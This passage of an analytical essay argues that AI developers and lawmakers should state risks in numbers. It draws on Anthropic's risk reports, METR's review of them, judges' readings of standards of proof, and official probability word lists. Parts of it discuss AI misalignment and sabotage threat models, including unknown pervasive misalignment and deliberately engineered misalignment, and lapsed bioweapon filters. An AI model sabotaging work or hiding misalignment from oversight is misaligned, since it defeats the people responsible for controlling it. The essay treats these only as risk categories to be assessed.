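| Automated research that rapidly speeds up progress in key fields | "Very low" |
| Help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

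The executive summary gives these ratings without probabilities or ranges. Ranking them also takes some guesswork. "Very low but not negligible" is presumably a higher risk than "very low", but that would seem to imply that "very low" means negligible.

Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that its work therefore passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Under such a test, the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefits, so it matters how low the risks are. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths if "low" means a 1% chance, and 10 if it means one in a million. Benefits that easily justify 10 expected deaths could fall far short of justifying 100,000.

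The report does use a number to describe how bad sabotage could be. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more in relative terms. But the passage doesn't give a starting probability. A 50% increase would raise a 2% chance to 3%, adding 1 in 100, but it would raise a 1 in 10,000 chance to 1.5 in 10,000, adding only 1 in 20,000.

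Anthropic's wording for this kind of risk changed several times over the following months. In April, the company kept its rating at "very low" for its new Claude Mythos Preview model, but described the risk as "higher than for previous models" (*Alignment Risk Update*, 2026). In June, it changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of a system card, its published account of a model's abilities and safety tests, to match a later section (Anthropic, 2026). Before the correction, readers had no figure they could use to work out which phrase was wrong.

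Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July, and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's main argument led to "very low", and that it then chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

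The new rating thus combines an estimate of the risk with doubt about the evidence. In February, Anthropic had stated the two separately for new weapons, rating the risk "low" and noting "substantial uncertainty" alongside it. A reader who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks a catastrophe has become more likely or trusts its own evidence less.

The risk rating for automated research is even more confusing. A post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the rating stayed at "low", though with less conviction because the best tests had become too easy for the models. But the table in the February report rated the risk "very low", while the text called it "low for the time being". The August rating is therefore an increase from the table but not from the text.

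Mowshowitz welcomes the August report's definitions, which cover terms such as "pervasive", "known" and "severe". "Low" is not among the definitions he lists.

Stating risk in numbers would not have prevented every problem with these reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed in August that the filters had been missing from those chats for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its February assessment of the risk from existing kinds of weapons. It had the facts wrong in February, so a percentage would also have been wrong.

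### METR's objection to "very low"

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because people had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

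Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a million.

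Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and in the end 15 people answered "unlikely" and one never answered directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could push the results down. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because its experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is.

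The survey question also did not fully match the danger. Anthropic argued that a model unable to fully automate research posed little risk of this kind. METR replied that a model could greatly speed up research while humans still chose the direction of the research, and that this could also be dangerous.

METR recommended that future surveys either offer "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, as an answer or let people enter any percentage. It chose 1% because it considered that closer to what "very low" means. The survey's answers were compatible with almost any probability up to 50%, so they could not support a claim of "very low" in that sense. Anthropic might have made up for this by arguing that even a model with this ability would rarely cause a catastrophe, but it would have needed evidence for that too.

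The reviewers also needed a number to explain what was wrong with the evidence for a verbal claim. Yet they gave no number for their own conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is "very low". METR and Anthropic agree on that phrase, but one might mean 1 in 200 and the other 1 in 2 million.

METR's independence had a limit, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR discloses this and reports that Anthropic removed nothing.

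### Multiplying words

The August report gives a more formal argument about misalignment. As Mowshowitz sets it out, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected harm that remains after mitigation, and divides the part its scenarios cover into three kinds of misalignment. One kind is already known. Another is unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a broad range of situations, and the last is unknown and appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the company multiplies three quantities:

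risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

The formula works with numbers, but Anthropic rates its parts in words. Suppose a developer rates both the probability and the unmitigated fraction "low". Their product is 1 in 10,000 if "low" means 1%, but 1 in 100 if it means 10%. For the same expected harm, the two readings give risks that differ a hundredfold. If the words for the expected harm leave another factor of ten open, the difference grows to a thousandfold.

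The report's own phrases leave a similar gap between readings. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks the harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take this to mean a 0.1% probability of misalignment, with 20% of the harm remaining after mitigation. Another might take it to mean a 5% probability, with 45% remaining. Multiplying each pair gives 1 in 5,000 for the first reader and about 1 in 44 for the second. Most of the difference comes from "very unlikely", where the readings differ by a factor of 50, compared with a little more than two for "somewhat likely". Vague words are most misleading when they describe small probabilities, and the probabilities of catastrophes are usually small.

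There is also no rule for multiplying or adding words, so the author has to choose whether two "lows" make a "very low" or another "low". When risks are added, though, the total cannot be smaller than the largest of them. Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk therefore cannot be "very low".

Anthropic could defend using words by saying that it doesn't know the numbers. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with this because he doubts that anyone can measure the parts of the formula, though he accepts it as true by definition. An invented 3% would make the argument look more exact than it is, but a range would avoid that problem. A developer who wrote "between 0.1% and 5%" would admit as much ignorance as one who wrote "very unlikely", and readers could put the range into the multiplication and see how wide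 the result was.

Dividing the risk into parts is still useful without numbers, because critics can see which step they reject. Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, given Anthropic's definitions. He rejects the claim that its harm is somewhat likely to be mitigated, since people are unlikely to have dealt with a problem they haven't noticed. He is also objecting to the form of the argument, because the likelihood of mitigation has to be estimated for cases in which this misalignment already exists, not for average cases. He still agrees with the overall rating of "low", but so could one reader who puts the risk at 1 in 5,000 and another who puts it at 1 in 44.

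## How do judges interpret verbal standards of proof?

Judges may have to interpret phrases such as "material risk". Researchers have surveyed judges about the probabilities they attach to older legal phrases, and in 2004 an American appeals court used one of these surveys to overturn a finding of guilt.

Several young men robbed a woman at night in Washington, D.C. Almost a month later she picked out a photograph of a 16-year-old, whom the court called As.H., and rated her certainty at "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. She repeated the rating at his trial. The prosecution had no other evidence that he was involved, but the trial judge found him guilty.

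In *In re As.H.* (2004), Judge Schwelb, writing for two of the three appeal judges, took her rating to mean a 20% to 30% chance that As.H. was innocent. He held that this chance was too high for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". He cited a survey in which about a third of judges put that standard at 100%, another third at 90% or 95%, and most of the rest at 80% or 85%. He concluded that very few of them, if any, would accept 80%, and that none would accept 70%.

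Judge Farrell dissented and called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". He pointed out that the witness had also described herself as "very certain". She may have thought a higher number meant absolute certainty, which the law does not require.

The survey doesn't support Schwelb's conclusion either. He relied on a summary in a legal treatise and described the survey as a study of judges in Chicago, but *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports that it covered state and federal trial judges throughout the country. Of the 347 judges whose answers it gives on a scale from 0 to 10, 108 (31%) would convict at 8 or less, and 27 (8%) at 7 or less. Nearly a third would have accepted a probability that Schwelb thought almost no judge would accept. His decision may still have been right, since he also had reasons to doubt a stranger's identification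 of someone she had seen at night and under stress.

### Three surveys over four decades

Simon mailed her questionnaire to 1,200 judges in the late 1960s, and a third replied. She and Mahan then put many of the same questions to 69 jurors and 88 students. For *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) sent a questionnaire to every federal judge in 1981, and 195 completed it, rating nine phrases from 0% to 100%. For *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016) surveyed 124 judges between 2007 and 2012, nearly all from state courts, who rated six standards in five-point steps. They handed out the questionnaire at training conferences, where almost everyone filled it in.

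The table gives the average answers as percentages. The standard deviations in brackets show how far answers typically fall from the average. Seltzer and colleagues calculated the standard deviations for all three surveys. Most of the averages shown for McCauliff's survey are their recalculations, which differ slightly from hers.

| Standard | Typical use | Simon and Mahan | McCauliff | Seltzer and colleagues |
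|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | Stopping and frisking someone | not asked | 30.9 (15.1) | 42.1 (22.5) |
| Probable cause | Arrests and searches | not asked | 45.5 (12.8) | 49.7 (16.6) |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | not asked | not asked | 55.3 (17.6) |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil trials | 61.3 (11.2) | 56.0 (10.5) | 54.4 (5.4) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | not asked | 75.0 (not calculated) | 73.4 (10.6) |
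| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | 88.9 (10.7) | 90.8 (6.8) | 90.1 (7.0) |

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" averages about 90% in all three surveys. The seriousness of the crime made little difference to Simon's judges, who averaged 92% for murder and 87% for petty theft. Jurors separated the criminal and civil standards much less than judges did, averaging 79% for "beyond a reasonable doubt" and 77% for "preponderance of the evidence".

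Judges disagree more than an average near 90% might suggest. In the latest survey, the range within one standard deviation of the average is about 83% to 97%. A judge at 83% would convict despite a 17% chance that the defendant is innocent, almost six times the 3% chance that a judge at 97% would accept. If they applied the same standards to a developer's claim that its model was safe, the first judge would likewise accept almost six times the chance that the claim was false.

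### Judge Weinstein's poll

For *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein polled ten judges of his federal court, the Eastern District of New York. He had to decide whether Daniel Fatico, who had pleaded guilty in a hijacking case, belonged to the Gambino crime family. Membership would mean a much longer sentence.

All ten judges put "preponderance of the evidence" at just over 50%. Nine gave a figure for "beyond a reasonable doubt", ranging from 76% to 95%, and the tenth said he could not estimate it. Weinstein suggested 95% or more. The witness in As.H.'s case would have satisfied two of the nine judges at 80% certainty and six at 85%. This supports Farrell's argument that trivial differences in a rating should not decide a case.

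Weinstein applied the standard of "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence" to Fatico. Eight judges equated it with a probability, ranging from about 65% to 90%, and one rated it above "beyond a reasonable doubt", although the law treats it as less demanding. Weinstein set it at about 80%, found that the evidence reached "at least 80%", and imposed a sentence that he expected to add about five years in a high-security prison.

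Weinstein thought such differences rarely changed a verdict. He estimated from experience that the exact figure for "beyond a reasonable doubt" matters in no more than one criminal case in ten, because guilt is usually either clear or very doubtful. Close cases may be more common in AI regulation, where officials would often have to judge a new model with little evidence.

### Where judges agree

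Judges agree fairly well about the standards that decide trials but poorly about those they apply alone before a trial. In the survey by Seltzer and colleagues, the standard deviations of judges' answers were 5 to 11 percentage points for the trial standards and 17 to 23 for the others. Answers for "probable cause" ranged from 20% or below to above 90%. About a third of judges put "substantial probability" at 50% or lower, while one in six put it above 70%. Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the same facts will lead to different rulings on searches, arrests and bail, depending on the judge.

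Part of this contrast could come from the scale, because answers that average 90% have less room to spread upwards than answers near 50%. But the scale can't explain why judges agreed most closely on "preponderance of the evidence", which is near the middle. That standard also has the most numerical definition, since courts explain it as "more likely than not".

The contrast was weaker in McCauliff's survey, where the standard deviation was 10.5 points for "preponderance of the evidence" and 12.8 for "probable cause". The evidence for a large gap between the two groups of standards therefore comes mainly from one other survey, of 124 judges. Although "preponderance of the evidence" has a nearly numerical definition, ten of Simon's judges put it at 10 out of 10, and one of McCauliff's thought it required complete certainty.

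### Different standards with nearly the same number

"Probable cause" is supposed to be a lower standard than "preponderance of the evidence". Police need reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, but the District of Columbia's appeal court has explained that this belief need not be more likely true than false. Yet the judges surveyed by Seltzer and colleagues put probable cause at 49.7% on average and preponderance at 54.4%, less than five points apart. The researchers conclude that judges confuse the two standards.

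The averages alone don't prove this, because very high and very low answers for "probable cause" cancel out. The individual answers are better evidence, since about half the judges put "probable cause" above 50%. The term probably misleads them, because in ordinary English "probable" means more likely than not.

The size of the gap is less certain. It was about 11 points in McCauliff's later survey, but the survey's five-point steps affected the result, because a judge who took "preponderance of the evidence" to mean 50.1% had to choose between 50% and 55%. Weinstein's colleagues could write any figure, and none of them gave one above 51%.

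Judges also distinguish between phrases that the law treats as equivalent. The Supreme Court equates "probable cause" with "reasonable cause", but in McCauliff's own figures, judges put "probable cause" at 45% on average and "reasonable cause" at 41%. If a legislature uses two words for the same level of risk, some judges may therefore assume that it meant two different levels. It also can't count on judges to notice the change if it replaces "unreasonable" with "material".

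### Stated numbers and actual decisions

None of the three surveys got answers from a random sample of judges. Two-thirds of the judges Simon contacted never replied, and Seltzer and colleagues questioned whoever came to the conferences. The surveys may also have missed judges who dislike percentages. Several judges wrote to McCauliff that they could not use percentages, often because they saw proof as a matter of quality rather than quantity.

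Judges may also give the answer that legal doctrine expects and then rule differently. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, tested this in Switzerland, where a judge in an ordinary civil case is supposed to be fully convinced. Legal writers who put a number on this standard usually set it above 90%. Judges and court clerks read about a disputed loan of 20,000 francs with no written contract, decided the case, and said how strongly they believed the claimant.

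When Schweizer asked the judges directly, they gave a high threshold, in line with doctrine. But their decisions implied that a claimant had an even chance of winning when the judge was only 63% convinced. Schweizer compares this with an earlier estimate of 70% for Israeli trial lawyers, whose civil standard is "preponderance of the evidence". The two groups acted on similar levels of belief, even though the judges' standard is supposed to require more than 90% and the Israeli standard just over 50%.

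A single hypothetical loan dispute, with no real money at stake, cannot show how judges rule in general. But it is a reason for caution about Pi, Parisi and Luppi's *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019), which cites surveys and mock-jury studies to argue that similar defendants get different verdicts because people understand "reasonable doubt" differently. The number a person gives for a standard of proof may not predict how they decide.

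The Supreme Court has said that "probable cause" can't be defined precisely or turned into percentages, so judges had no official figure to recite. Their answers about this standard are therefore less likely to be recited doctrine, and probably do reflect real differences in how they understand it.

### Which legal phrases do AI rules resemble?

None of these surveys asked about the phrases in AI law, so any comparison is an inference. "Material risk", "unreasonable risk" and "acceptable" risk seem closer to "probable cause" and "substantial probability" than to the standards that decide trials. "Preponderance of the evidence" is fixed just above even odds, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is close to certainty, whereas the Supreme Court calls "probable cause" and "reasonable suspicion" "fluid concepts" that depend on context. That description would also fit "unreasonable risk". Judges would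 probably also apply the AI phrases without a jury. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, a federal court would decide whether a risk was "foreseeable and material".

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is the closest match, because it starts at a "reasonable belief" and McCauliff asked judges about "reasonable cause to believe". Of the 166 judges who gave a figure, 64 put the phrase at 30% or lower and 30 put it at 60% or higher. If judges read New York's phrase the same way, the first group would say the deadline had started to run for a developer that thought an incident 40% likely, and the second group would say it had not.

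Courts have long experience with "unreasonable" risks in negligence cases and "material" facts in business disputes, and their rulings on AI could gradually narrow the meaning of these words. But "probable cause" has been in the US Constitution since 1791, and judges still disagree widely about what it means. "Clear and convincing evidence" is more encouraging. Its definition contains no number, yet three-quarters of the judges surveyed by Seltzer and colleagues put it between 61% and 80%, perhaps because it lies between two better-known standards. A legislature could try to place "material risk" between similar reference points, such as a familiar risk that is clearly too high and another that is clearly low enough.

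Disagreement about phrases in AI regulation could still be much wider than in these surveys, because the legal standards describe how sure a judge must be, while "material risk" limits how likely a harm may be. Two judges who put "probable cause" at 20% and 80% differ by a factor of four. If one judge thinks a risk of catastrophe becomes material at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million, they differ by a factor of 10,000. Both would probably answer 0% on a questionnaire with steps of five percentage points, which would hide their disagreement.

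## Do fixed definitions or numbers make people decide more alike?

A legislature worried that judges will interpret its words differently can define them more fully or express them as a number. Psychologists have tested both approaches with mock jurors, who read about an invented case and give a verdict. In the best-known test, summarised in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) had students decide mock trials under different standards of proof. Changing the legal definition did not change the verdicts, but when the researchers stated the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, students ruled against the defendant less often as the number rose.

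Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), attributes the difference to the scale. Jurors know that percentages run from 0 to 100, so they can see how demanding 91% is, but they can't see where "clear and convincing" falls between doubt and certainty. The review counts definitions that combined a percentage with the legal wording as successful, although the combination had failed in one of the 1985 experiments.

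Jurors who are given a higher number demand more proof on average, but jurors who are all given 91% could still disagree, because each has to judge how likely the defendant is to be guilty, given the testimony.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Reasonable Doubt Instructions* (Au, 2018), 704 people read about an armed robbery and gave a verdict under either a 91% standard or the usual verbal one. The number did not make them understand or apply the standard more consistently. The results of a smaller thesis, *Determinations of mental retardation*, are more favourable to numbers, but they don't show that numbers make people agree more. It asked 139 students whether a defendant had an intellectual disability, and putting the standard in numbers significantly affected their answers.

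### What verbal definitions can do

Blunt wording sometimes changes the standard people apply when legal wording does not. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, by Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, reviews a 1976 experiment in which Norbert Kerr and colleagues had 645 students act as jurors in a simulated rape trial. Jurors who read that a reasonable doubt meant "any doubt" set a significantly higher standard than jurors who read that it meant a "substantial" one. But the students' understanding still varied so much that more of the juries failed to reach a verdict.

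A definition can also increase disagreement. Dhami and colleagues report that mock jurors differed more when the instruction was to be "sure" of guilt, as in Britain, than when nobody defined the standard. They add that a single person may accept anything from about 50% to over 90% as a meaning of "reasonable doubt". People may therefore disagree partly because each of them has no fixed figure in mind.

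White and Cicchini (2019), in *Is Reasonable Doubt Self-Defining?*, tested how jurors decide when they are told the name of a standard of proof but not what it means. According to the abstract, which Cicchini posted on his blog The Legal Watchdog, conviction rates did not differ significantly between "reasonable doubt" and the two lower civil standards. Nearly everyone who thought more than 65% of the evidence favoured the prosecution voted guilty, and nearly everyone who thought less than 60% did voted not guilty.

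These jurors agreed closely on a threshold of 65%, far below the roughly 90% that judges give for "beyond a reasonable doubt". So people can decide alike without deciding as the law intends. The 65% may be partly an artefact, since jurors who have settled on a verdict can rate the evidence to match it, but it is close to the 63% that Schweizer inferred from Swiss judges' decisions.

### Jurors who set the number aside

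Even a clear number and clear evidence may not be enough to make people decide alike. In *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability* (Lariviere, 2015), the defendant had to pay if he was at least 51% likely to have caused the damage. Participants then read that the likelihood was 5%, 50%, 51% or 95%, so they only had to compare two numbers. Of the 354 participants, 57.6% decided correctly, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

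Most of them seem to have rejected the rule rather than misunderstood it. Of the 90 people who said they had used the standard, 95.6% got the answer right. The other 264 wanted more evidence or a different kind of evidence, and only 44.7% of them got it right. This gap may overstate how well the rule works for people who accept it, since someone who happened to answer correctly could claim afterwards to have followed it. Half of the likelihoods were also right at the boundary, where people may feel most uneasy about letting one percentage point decide a case.

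Legal training may not remove that unease. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) tested a 51% definition of the civil standard of proof on 67 law students, using evidence that put the likelihood of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. According to the thesis's subtitle, probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment".

### Official word lists

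Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies often express probability in words but publish a numerical range for each term. The idea goes back to Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA. In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, and was disturbed that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much less. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he proposed fixed meanings, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 percentage points.

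American intelligence analysts now use a list of seven terms from a directive called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, has its own list, and the European Union has one for the side effects of medicines. The table gives the three lowest terms on each list.

| List | Lowest | Second lowest | Third lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
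| US intelligence | "almost no chance": 1–5% | "very unlikely": 5–20% | "unlikely": 20–45% |
| Climate panel | "exceptionally unlikely": below 1% | "very unlikely": below 10% | "unlikely": below 33% |
| EU medicines | "very rare": below 0.01% | "rare": 0.01–0.1% | "uncommon": 0.1–1% |

The lists that define terms such as "unlikely" in numbers differ. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist, while METR wanted Anthropic's staff survey to define "very unlikely" as below 1%. An AI developer that adopted one of these lists would have to say which one it was using.

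### Do readers follow the lists?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people sentences from a climate report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, others could also open the official list of definitions at any time, and the rest saw a range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

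The official maximum for "very unlikely" is 10%, but the median reading was 33% without printed ranges and 17% with them. Printing the ranges reduced the share of readings outside the official range only from 53% to 41%, so many people misread a term even with its definition next to it. Being able to open the list helped only slightly.

The errors were consistently towards 50%. In a 2012 survey of 556 people by the same researchers, also described in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, respondents took "very likely", officially above 90%, to mean roughly 65% to 75%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found the same tendency in all 25 samples, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Printed ranges also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages. That would be useful in the AI Act, which has to mean the same thing in all 24 official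 EU languages.

Readers interpret a probability term much more consistently with its official definition when the definition appears right beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American intelligence list on 924 people. They mainly measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, shares 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 66% when the range followed the word in brackets, and 32% when readers had no guide. Providing a link to the list, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not substantially improve the overlap. Wintle and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study of the climate terms opened the linked list only one time in eight.

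If an AI law defines "material risk" in a separate article, or a company defines "low" in a glossary, the definition may therefore be of little help to ordinary readers. Lawyers are more likely to look it up.

Budescu also proposes fitting the official ranges to how people ordinarily use the words. When he rescored British and Australian answers against ranges based on American usage, about 40% matched, compared with 26% for the climate panel's own ranges. That improvement came only from changing the definitions, not from better understanding. Fitting ranges to usage suits a scientific report, whose writers can pick whichever word fits their estimate. A legislature that wants a particular limit can't widen it to match how people talk, so it would need a different word or a printed number.

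Policymakers' lack of objections to the climate panel's terms is weak evidence that they understood them as intended, because people usually assume that everyone else understands a word as they do. Kent's colleagues had not objected to "serious possibility" either. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the panel's summaries for policymakers. He said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and that none "raised any serious objection". Policymakers may well understand these terms better than the public does, but the lack of objections does little to show it.

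### Very small probabilities

The intelligence and climate lists are poorly suited to catastrophic AI risk. The American intelligence list has no term for probabilities below 1%, and the climate panel's list has only one. A regulator therefore could not use either to distinguish a tolerable risk of a pandemic from an intolerable one, even if every reader followed the list perfectly.

The EU's terms for side effects cover much lower probabilities, but patients overestimate the risks they describe. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, asked 120 heart patients in Leeds how likely they were to suffer two side effects of their medicine. Patients who read that constipation was "common" estimated a 34% chance on average, and those who read that pancreatitis was "rare" estimated 18%. The official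 maximum for "rare" is 0.1%, so the average estimate was at least 180 times too high. Percentages removed most of the error, as patients who saw them gave average estimates of 8% for constipation and 2% for pancreatitis, but the pancreatitis estimate was still about 20 times too high.

Small probabilities are hard to grasp as numbers too. In *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples* (2001), Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer found that only about a fifth of participants could convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people that a chemical plant's yearly chance of a deadly accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant about equally dangerous, regardless of which one they saw. They could tell the risks apart only when given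 detailed comparisons to more familiar dangers.

Using words instead of numbers may not help people with weak numeracy. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites research in which less educated people varied more in how they interpreted verbal terms. It also cites an argument by Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues that numbers help people who struggle with statistics reason better. A public notice that states a one in a million limit would probably work best if it also gave a comparison.

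### How much precision is false?

Organisations often prefer words because an exact figure can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested whether the extra detail in numerical forecasts makes them more accurate. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics into the bands that verbal terms represent, including the seven terms used in American intelligence, and scored both versions against what happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the original numbers contained useful information that the verbal terms would have lost.

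The tournament provides little evidence about forecasting catastrophes, because its forecasters answered only hundreds of questions. If a thousand unrelated events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, about one of them should occur. With fewer events, it is hard to tell whether 1 in 1,000 was a better estimate than 1 in 10,000. Precision may be just as valuable for such small probabilities, but the tournament could not have shown it.

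A range avoids false precision only if its author chooses the width honestly. In the 2009 climate experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave one group narrower ranges than the official ones, and that group interpreted the terms more narrowly. For "very likely", the typical spread a reader allowed fell from 23 percentage points to 11. The researchers take this as a sign that readers respond well to precise information. But they had made up the narrow ranges for the experiment, and readers trusted the ranges anyway. A developer that published an unjustifiably narrow range for its model's risk could expect readers to trust it too.

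Dhami and Mandel (2022) favour numbers in their review *Communicating Uncertainty Using Words and Numbers*. They find that people who give estimates like to use words, while people who have to make important decisions prefer to receive numbers. Vague words also help forecasters keep their credibility after a mistake, because an event called "unlikely" can still happen. Dhami and Mandel doubt that attaching ranges to words solves the problem, though the climate and intelligence experiments suggest that it solves part of it.

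### From lay readers to regulators

Most of these participants were students, patients or members of the public, while the people who apply AI rules will often be engineers, lawyers and officials. Some researchers cited in *Legal Standards By The Numbers* argue that professionals such as doctors and engineers read verbal probabilities more consistently than lay people. But Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that weather forecasters, who learn to link particular phrases to particular numbers, vary as much as anyone else when the context changes. Severity is part of that context, so an official might read "unlikely" differently for a power cut and a pandemic.

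Weak numeracy is less of a problem for an engineer who checks a risk estimate against a limit. She can see that 3 in 10,000 exceeds 1 in 10,000 without an intuitive sense of how small 1 in 10,000 is. Legislators do need that sense to choose the limit, as do members of the public deciding whether they approve of it.

Officials might also set a numerical rule aside. A regulator who distrusts a developer's calculation may want more or different evidence, as Lariviere's participants did, even when the estimated risk is below the limit. That is a mistake in a mock trial, where the evidence is fixed, but it may be good judgement for a new AI model, because the calculation could be wrong. A standard of proof alongside the limit would allow the regulator to ask for that evidence.

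## Why have courts resisted putting proof into numbers, and does that apply to AI?

American judges and legal scholars have argued for more than fifty years about whether numbers belong in legal proof. Part of the argument is about mathematical evidence, such as the rarity of a fingerprint. The rest is about whether the standard of proof should be a number, so that jurors would convict if they were, for example, 95% sure of guilt. A court could accept mathematical evidence without accepting a numerical standard, or vice versa.

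### The one in 12 million couple

In June 1964 someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away, and a neighbour saw a blonde with a ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description. The victim could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver, and the neighbour had not been sure he recognised Malcolm at a police line-up.

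The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) lists them as 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted.

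In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of his six figures. He also should not have multiplied them, because the features overlap. Most men with beards, for example, have moustaches too. His calculation ignored the possibility that the witnesses were wrong or that the driver wore a false beard.

The prosecutor's argument would have been wrong even if the figure had been correct. One in 12 million was supposed to be the chance that a random couple would fit the description, but the prosecutor treated it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. If 24 million couples could have been in the area, about two of them would fit, and a couple that fits would have roughly an even chance of being innocent. The judges calculated that with 12 million possible couples, at least one of which fits, there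 is about a 41% chance that another does too.

The judges did not ban mathematics from trials, and courts have since accepted a good deal of it. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA “Match” Statistics* reports that in 2008 the same court let juries hear how rare a DNA profile is, even when police had found the suspect by searching a database. According to *Probabilities and Proof*, blood tests for paternity produce inherently probabilistic evidence, so courts in those cases could hardly avoid numbers.

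Numeric standards of proof are much rarer, although Tribe mentions a Swedish parking case that came close to one. An officer had noted the position of the air valves on two of a car's tyres and found them unchanged more than an hour later. The driver said he had left and come back. The court put the chance of both valves returning to the same positions at 1 in 144 and acquitted him, but added that four matching valves, at 1 in 20,736, would have proved his guilt. The court assumed that a car's wheels turn independently, the same mistake the prosecutor made in Los Angeles.

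### Bayes' rule for jurors

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed a sounder way to use such evidence. They imagined a woman found stabbed to death after a violent quarrel with her boyfriend, who had hit her before. A palm print on the knife resembled his, and at most 1 person in 1,000 had such a print.

Jurors need to know how far the print should change their minds. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer if they first say how likely they thought the boyfriend's guilt was without the print. This starting figure is called a prior. Suppose a juror's prior is 25%, and picture 4,000 such cases. In 1,000 of them the boyfriend used the knife, and Finkelstein and Fairley assume that he always leaves a matching print. In the other 3,000 somebody else did, and a matching print turns up by coincidence in 3. So 1,003 cases have a matching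 print, and the boyfriend is the killer in 1,000 of them, or 99.7%. As a formula:

probability of guilt given the print = (0.25 × 1) ÷ (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.001) ≈ 0.997

An expert would show jurors a table of results, and each juror would look up his or her own prior:

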